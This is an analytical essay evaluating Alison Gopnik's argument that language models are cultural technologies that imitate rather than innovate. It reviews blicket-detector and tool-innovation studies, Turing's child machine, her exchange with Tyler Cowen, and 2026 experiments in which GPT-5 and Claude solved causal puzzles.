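GPT-3 did badly at finding blickets. It named all three of the new machine's blocks every time, so it gets no credit for including the right ones. The scoring was slightly harsh, because the scripted question about which objects were blickets wasn't limited to the third machine, and three of the six "wrong" blocks in the first row really were blickets on the earlier machines. GPT-3 also chose the right rule both times, though random guessing would do that one time in four.

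PaLM did much better, naming exactly the right blocks in four of its eight answers, though the column doesn't mention this. The scoring helped it somewhat, because its answers to the plain script ran on indefinitely and the researchers counted only the first two sentences. Both times PaLM correctly picked out two blickets from the plain script, it went on to contradict itself about the rule. Some of its mistakes on the script with sample answers look like the imitation Gopnik described. The sample answers for the unclear demonstrations said that one block was a blicket and another was "maybe" one, and PaLM answered in the same form even though the evidence about the new machine was conclusive.

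### Was the comparison equal?

Gopnik called the test an equal playing field, although the children could experiment and the language models could only read. In one respect this favoured the models, because their script contained enough evidence to identify the blickets, which many of the children never collected. But the children could see the blocks and repeat a test if they were unsure, while the models had to keep track of a "teal prism" and a "pink frustum" in a long paragraph. The results also come from 85 children but only one reported answer per model for each script.

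The difference matters most for Gopnik's conclusion that solving a new problem ultimately requires experiments, like the ones the children did. The language models had no opportunity to experiment, so the test couldn't show whether they would have done it well. It did show a real weakness in inference, because the models often drew the wrong conclusion from evidence someone else had gathered. The two groups also can't be compared on working out the machine's rule, because the researchers doubted that 4-year-olds could give a meaningful answer and didn't score the children on it.

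Kosoy and colleagues did test two reinforcement learning programs that could experiment. The programs practised on simulated block machines for up to three million steps. They learned the arrangements they had practised but did badly on ones the researchers had held back. This supports Gopnik's general point better than the GPT-3 result does, although the researchers caution that there were only a handful of arrangements to learn from. The programs also started with no knowledge of the world, while the children had had at least four years to learn about objects and switches.

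Researchers had been publishing papers on blicket detectors since 2000, though Gopnik was right that nobody had written about these particular machines before. Yiu and colleagues in her group later tested language models and found that some cited the laboratory's own articles as the source of their answers.

### Turing's child

Gopnik called the experiment a second Turing test and said that Turing himself made childlike learning a requirement for true intelligence, which isn't quite what he wrote. Turing (1950) proposed one test, the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He discussed the child machine in the last part of the paper, as a way to build a machine that could play the game well. He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish the job in fifty years, and he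 suggested the child machine as a quicker method.

Turing did expect experimenters to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. But this was a way to choose between designs, and he never made learning like a child a condition for intelligence. His child also wasn't much like Gopnik's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and mostly discussed teaching by rewards, punishments and instructions, whereas Gopnik's children find things out for themselves. Her test is mostly her own idea, and it is a good one, stricter than Turing's in an important way.

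### A library that writes

The comparison with a library has an obvious weakness. A library reader who asks about Shakespeare gets books that people wrote, whereas a language model may produce a paragraph that nobody has ever written.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show that Gopnik's view can survive this objection. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him only because the biographer did, and the photocopier needs no thoughts about him. A simple program could take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name at random. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful. The words get their meaning from the people who used them before, and the sentence gets its structure from the original. Language models do something similar on a far larger scale. They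 produce intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

They then raise a harder problem, involving a name that GPT-4 made up. They asked it to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", evidently Robespierre, who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined in the Thermidorian Reaction. Nobody had called Robespierre that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier writers. The simplest explanation may be that the model intended the name to refer to him. Interpretationism, a philosophical theory, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. On that theory, the example would be evidence that the model has them.

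A defender of the library view could answer that the intention comes from the person who typed the request, or from the person who reads the reply. Lederman and Mahowald object to the first answer that the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random text generator had produced the request. They find the appeal to readers more promising, but think it has trouble explaining why a sentence that the wind blows into the sand means nothing. Much depends on whether one accepts interpretationism, which many philosophers don't. Still, the example shows that calling the models cultural technologies doesn't by itself settle whether they are agents.

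Gopnik's own reply is about knowledge more than meaning. Yiu and colleagues accept that language models produce new text, and point out that a Wikipedia entry is also new text that none of its editors could have written alone. They also accept that generalising from familiar actions can sometimes produce a kind of innovation, as when someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf works out that a longer ladder will reach a higher one. But they argue that striking innovations require inferences that go beyond the information people already have.

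This reply addresses the objection that libraries don't write, but the Wikipedia example is less helpful than it seems. People combine the sources for a Wikipedia entry and can check them against the world, whereas a language model combines its sources itself. The reply also makes the column's distinction between imitation and innovation less sharp, and Yiu and colleagues admit that it can be hard to tell from an answer which process produced it. Similarly, a student may pass an exam by understanding the subject or by remembering the lessons, and to find out which, an examiner has to set a question that the lessons didn't cover.

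## After ChatGPT: how the tone changed and how the claims fared

Gopnik's tone about AI had changed before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January 2015 she was playful, joking about LOLcats. By June 2017 she was hopeful, and in Scientific American she looked forward to working out how a child's brain functions and "then creating a digital version". The curious program in her May 2018 column looked like a step toward that. In November 2020 she could imagine machines so human that "we may need to give them mothers". By July 2022 she thought intelligence and agency were "the wrong categories" for a language model.

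Her tone may have changed partly because she was writing about different machines. The 2018 program learned by acting in a game and seeing what happened, and the AI that needed a mother was imaginary, whereas GPT-3 learned from text. Gopnik may have believed all along that a machine has to explore in order to learn as children do, and become less enthusiastic about AI when the industry took a different approach. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* of 31 October 2022, she contrasted "the creative 4-year-old" with "the predictable AI", but she still expected child psychology to be crucial to creating future technology.

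It is unclear whether she wrote about AI for the Journal again. In an account of one of her talks, the John Templeton Foundation mentions a Journal essay called "What Babies Can Teach AI" but gives no date. This may be another title for "The Ultimate Learning Machines", from October 2019.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

The 2023 paper by Yiu and colleagues sets out her argument most carefully. It distinguishes two things a mind can do with information. A mind can pass on what other people think, whether or not it is true, or it can infer what in the world produced the evidence and revise that conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. Yiu and colleagues argue that nothing in a language model's training is designed for the second. They also object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word implies that the model can otherwise tell true from false.

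They tested this with tools. Suppose you need to draw a circle without a compass, and you can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler goes with a compass but won't help, while the teapot has a round bottom you can trace. In the "innovation" half of the study, participants chose an object to solve problems like this one. In the "imitation" half, they chose the object that went best with the usual tool, so the expected answer in this example was the ruler.

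The participants were 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models. The models sometimes changed their answer when the options came in a different order, so each model saw every problem in all six orders. These are the percentages of expected answers:

| | Goes with the usual tool | Solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
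| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Random guessing would score 33 percent. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did far worse on the second task, so the association between ruler and compass probably misled it, as Gopnik's theory predicts. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months later, scored 76 percent. The adults did clearly better than GPT-4, but the children were only 9 points ahead. Based on the reported standard errors (3.2 points for the children, 4.3 for GPT-4), that gap is about 1.75 times its own standard error, slightly less than researchers usually require before ruling out chance.

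Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Imitation versus Innovation*, an earlier version from May 2023, did not include GPT-4 and called the models "much less capable" than adults and children at finding a new tool. The October version called them "less capable". Both concluded that the models are not innovators.

The task was also easier than inventing a tool. The hard part of using a teapot as a compass is thinking of the teapot, and the experimenters had already put it among the three options. The study shows that young children can see past a familiar association, which is impressive, but not that they would have thought of the teapot on their own.

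In the October version, Yiu and colleagues also added an exception for robots and reinforcement learning programs, particularly those that build a model of how their surroundings respond to their actions. They wrote that these systems seek the truth in something like the way children do. They considered the systems very limited compared with children, but closer to them in kind than language models are. They did not extend the exception to the reinforcement learning in ChatGPT, where people rate the answers. They thought such training might itself pass on culture, or might simply remove the most obvious mistakes.

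### Markets and stone soup

A library keeps what people wrote, so it is an awkward comparison for a machine that writes new sentences. A 2025 article in Science, *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, offered better comparisons. Gopnik's *Theoretical and Review Papers* lists her, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans as joint first authors. As *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises it, the article compares large models to markets and bureaucracies as well as to the printing press. All of these reorganise what people know and lose some of it in the process.

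The price of wheat, for instance, reflects what thousands of farmers and bakers know about harvests and customers. No single person set the price, and nobody could recover all their reasons from it. So a system can produce something new from many people's knowledge without having a mind, which answers the objection better than the library comparison does. The market comparison fails in a different way, because a market can't spend an afternoon fixing your software on request, as an AI model can.

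Gopnik also began using folk tales. *The Golem vs. Stone Soup* (2024), her talk at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, took its title from two of them. In the first, someone brings a clay figure to life and then can't control it, and she thinks most stories about AI are versions of this tale. In the second, travellers say they can make soup from stones, and the villagers improve it with carrots, onions and a chicken. In her version, technology executives promise intelligence from a few algorithms, then ask computer users for all their text and pictures. Willison (2025) quotes her essay "Stone Soup AI", in which she describes models as a way for people to use what others have created.

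In *Involuntary Stone Soup AI* (2025), the blogger lmorchard liked the story but objected that the companies took the ingredients without asking. Gopnik seems to agree, at least in part. At a gathering of scientists and film-makers in Los Angeles, probably in early 2026, she called for laws to regulate AI, pointing out that even a hot-dog stand has to follow many rules. The John Templeton Foundation reports that her framework includes giving creators a share of the profits, making someone liable for misinformation, and dealing with the power of the few companies that control the most advanced systems. In 2022 she had called for new institutions but had not described them.

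Several people in the audience worried that she was underestimating the danger of AI systems that influence life-and-death decisions. She replied that she did not mean to minimise the stakes, and that the golem story "is actually a distraction from the real worries". Her reply is weakened by the fact that a government can address both concerns, regulating misinformation and also testing whether an AI system evades control.

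The soup story explains well where a model's knowledge comes from. It is much less helpful for understanding what the model can do with that knowledge, since working scientists also learned nearly everything they know from other people.

### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen pressed Gopnik on this in an October 2025 interview for Conversations with Tyler. He said the Science article had ignored reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. He said these models could prove some theorems and that AI was making a new, if often minor, scientific discovery almost every day. Gopnik answered that reasoning models work like the other models. She said the web is full of people solving mathematics problems step by step, and a model can find the pattern in the steps and reproduce it, like a child who has learned the procedure for multiplication.

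That leaves out a large part of how developers train these models. They also give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. *REASONING GYM* (2025) is a library of such problems. This training can reinforce reasoning that no person has ever written down, as long as the answer is correct. By the standards of the 2023 paper, this should count as at least a partial move from passing on text towards seeking the truth.

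A well-known example of what such training can produce dates from 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move one time in 10,000. The move came from what the program had learned by playing against itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* uses it to illustrate the view of Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) that machines add new things to culture as well as transmitting old ones. Gopnik could accept this, since AlphaGo fits her exception for reinforcement learning. Reasoning models are harder to fit into her account because they learn from both human text and trial and error. When she explained to Cowen why they still make things up, she mentioned only the training that rewards answers people like.

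Cowen also said that GPT-5 would beat him on an economics test and would usually beat human economists on a problem he had just invented. Gopnik asked him who knows more, he or the Berkeley library. A library can hold more law than any lawyer without being a lawyer, and she wanted to know whether the model would have a new insight about economics or just apply existing methods. That's a fair question, but the comparison doesn't help answer it, because a library can't solve Cowen's new problem. She was less dogmatic than the comparison suggests, and added, "We'll actually see what happens."

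She also said what would impress her. She told Cowen she was looking for models that design experiments and discover something about the world that nobody around them knew. He said they already did this in biology. In Los Angeles, she said a system would be more like a 2-year-old if it could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result. So she does treat some possible agents differently, though she does not think current language models are among them.

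In July 2026 she published *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* in The Humanist Review of AI, adding a third story, about a digital child, to those of the golem and the soup. According to magCulture's *The Humanist Review of AI #1*, Microsoft AI funds the magazine, and the division's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, is its publisher. The essay's headline, which an editor may have written, doesn't include the "yet" from the title of her 2023 paper, which ended in "Cannot (Yet)".

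### The block machine again

According to the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik said in Los Angeles that 4-year-olds are very good at coming up with new ideas when they need them. She added, "Grownups, not so good. Large models, terrible." At the time, her laboratory was working on a study that contradicts much of what she said.

GPT-3 had only been able to read about other people's tests of the block machine. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, with Gopnik among the authors, let people and models run their own. They used four objects and called the active ones "nexioms", so that nobody could rely on having heard of blickets. Either any nexiom turned on the machine or all of them had to be there together. A participant had to identify exactly the right objects and the right rule:

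| | All nexioms needed | Any nexiom works |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

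GPT-5 did better than the adults under both rules. Samiei and colleagues more cautiously describe it as close to the adults and behind the "top" human performers, but they defined top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. They also suggest that models often explore less efficiently. That isn't obvious for GPT-5, which averaged 10.4 tests when it solved the harder rule, compared with 11.2 for the adults who solved it. GPT-5's 24 trials were six puzzles repeated four times, so its score is less certain than it would be with 24 different puzzles.

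A simplified version shows why the combination rule is harder. Suppose you know that exactly two of the four objects are nexioms. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes 12 hypotheses. You test one object alone. If the machine lights up, one nexiom is enough and this object is a nexiom, so three hypotheses remain. Samiei and colleagues measure this progress in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses before the test divided by the number after, so you have gained log₂(12/3), or 2 bits. If the machine stays dark, nine hypotheses remain and you have gained only log₂(12/9), or about 0.4 bits. Under the combination rule, the machine stays dark for every object you test alone, so learning is slow at first.

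Still, four objects can go on the machine in only 15 combinations, so a patient participant could try them all. The task therefore measures orderly testing and inference more than the ability to think of strange ideas, which Gopnik most admires in children.

Another group of adults watched a recording of someone else's tests instead of choosing their own. Under the combination rule, 45 percent of them identified the right objects, compared with 69 percent of the adults who had experimented. This supports Gopnik's view that acting on the world helps people learn. It also suggests that adults looked inflexible in the original block studies partly because they could only watch, and that reading a script may have handicapped GPT-3.

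Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, made the machine less predictable. All four work at the company Amigo AI and were testing software meant to improve a model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, first run without the software, solved both ordinary rules every time. They then made the rule change partway through, without saying in the instructions that it could. Blocks A and B together would light up the machine three times, after which only block C would.

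In 81 of 110 runs, Claude kept testing long enough to see evidence that the rule had changed, and in 79 of those it worked out the new one. In 12 other runs it stopped just after the change and gave the old answer. When the new rule required three blocks at once, its success rate after seeing the evidence fell to 80 percent in one set of runs, and the company's software raised it to 100 percent. Alderete and colleagues introduce the study by saying that current AI agents cannot revise their whole set of hypotheses, but their results suggest that Claude often could.

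They also review research less favorable to language models. GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the models tended to assume, as adults do, that one block was enough to activate the machine, and failed when it needed a combination. Dhole (2026) found that small models improved with size but remained far from flexible. Newer models may also have trained on blicket puzzles, which are included in the *REASONING GYM* library. Calling a blicket a nexiom would not stop a model from using what it had learned from those puzzles, though it's unknown whether GPT-5 or Claude trained on that library.

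None of these experiments included children, and the 2022 study of children exploring the machine did not ask them to name the rule, which the models now have to do. "Terrible" is no longer a fair description of the best models on Gopnik's own test, but we don't know whether they are better at it than 4-year-olds.

### Following a method or finding something out

It is hard to say whether a model that solves the block machine is imitating or innovating. Yiu and colleagues define imitation as generalising within what people already know, and innovation as going beyond it. When the rule changed secretly, Claude had to find out which blocks now worked, because the answer could not have been in any text it had learned from. But people have often described the method of testing things and comparing the results. Gopnik could say, as she told Cowen about mathematics, that the model was following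 a familiar procedure. An adult who solves the puzzle that way is also following one, so the definition doesn't distinguish the adult from the model.

Claude had more trouble when the machine was unreliable. In another experiment by Alderete and colleagues, the right pair of blocks lit it up only 70 percent of the time, and the instructions did not mention this either. When a test failed, the player had to repeat it to work out whether the blocks were wrong or the machine just hadn't worked that time. Claude succeeded in 73 to 77 percent of runs, and the company's software made no real difference.

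A model that tests a block and tries something else when the machine stays dark is exploring and changing course, which is some of what Gopnik asked for. But it has only text descriptions of the blocks, and she told Cowen that robotics, where a machine has to deal with real objects, was far behind. In that interview, she gave the example of her son at age two exploring a whole avocado with a spoon. He banged the avocado and turned it over, and much of what he tried didn't help him eat it.
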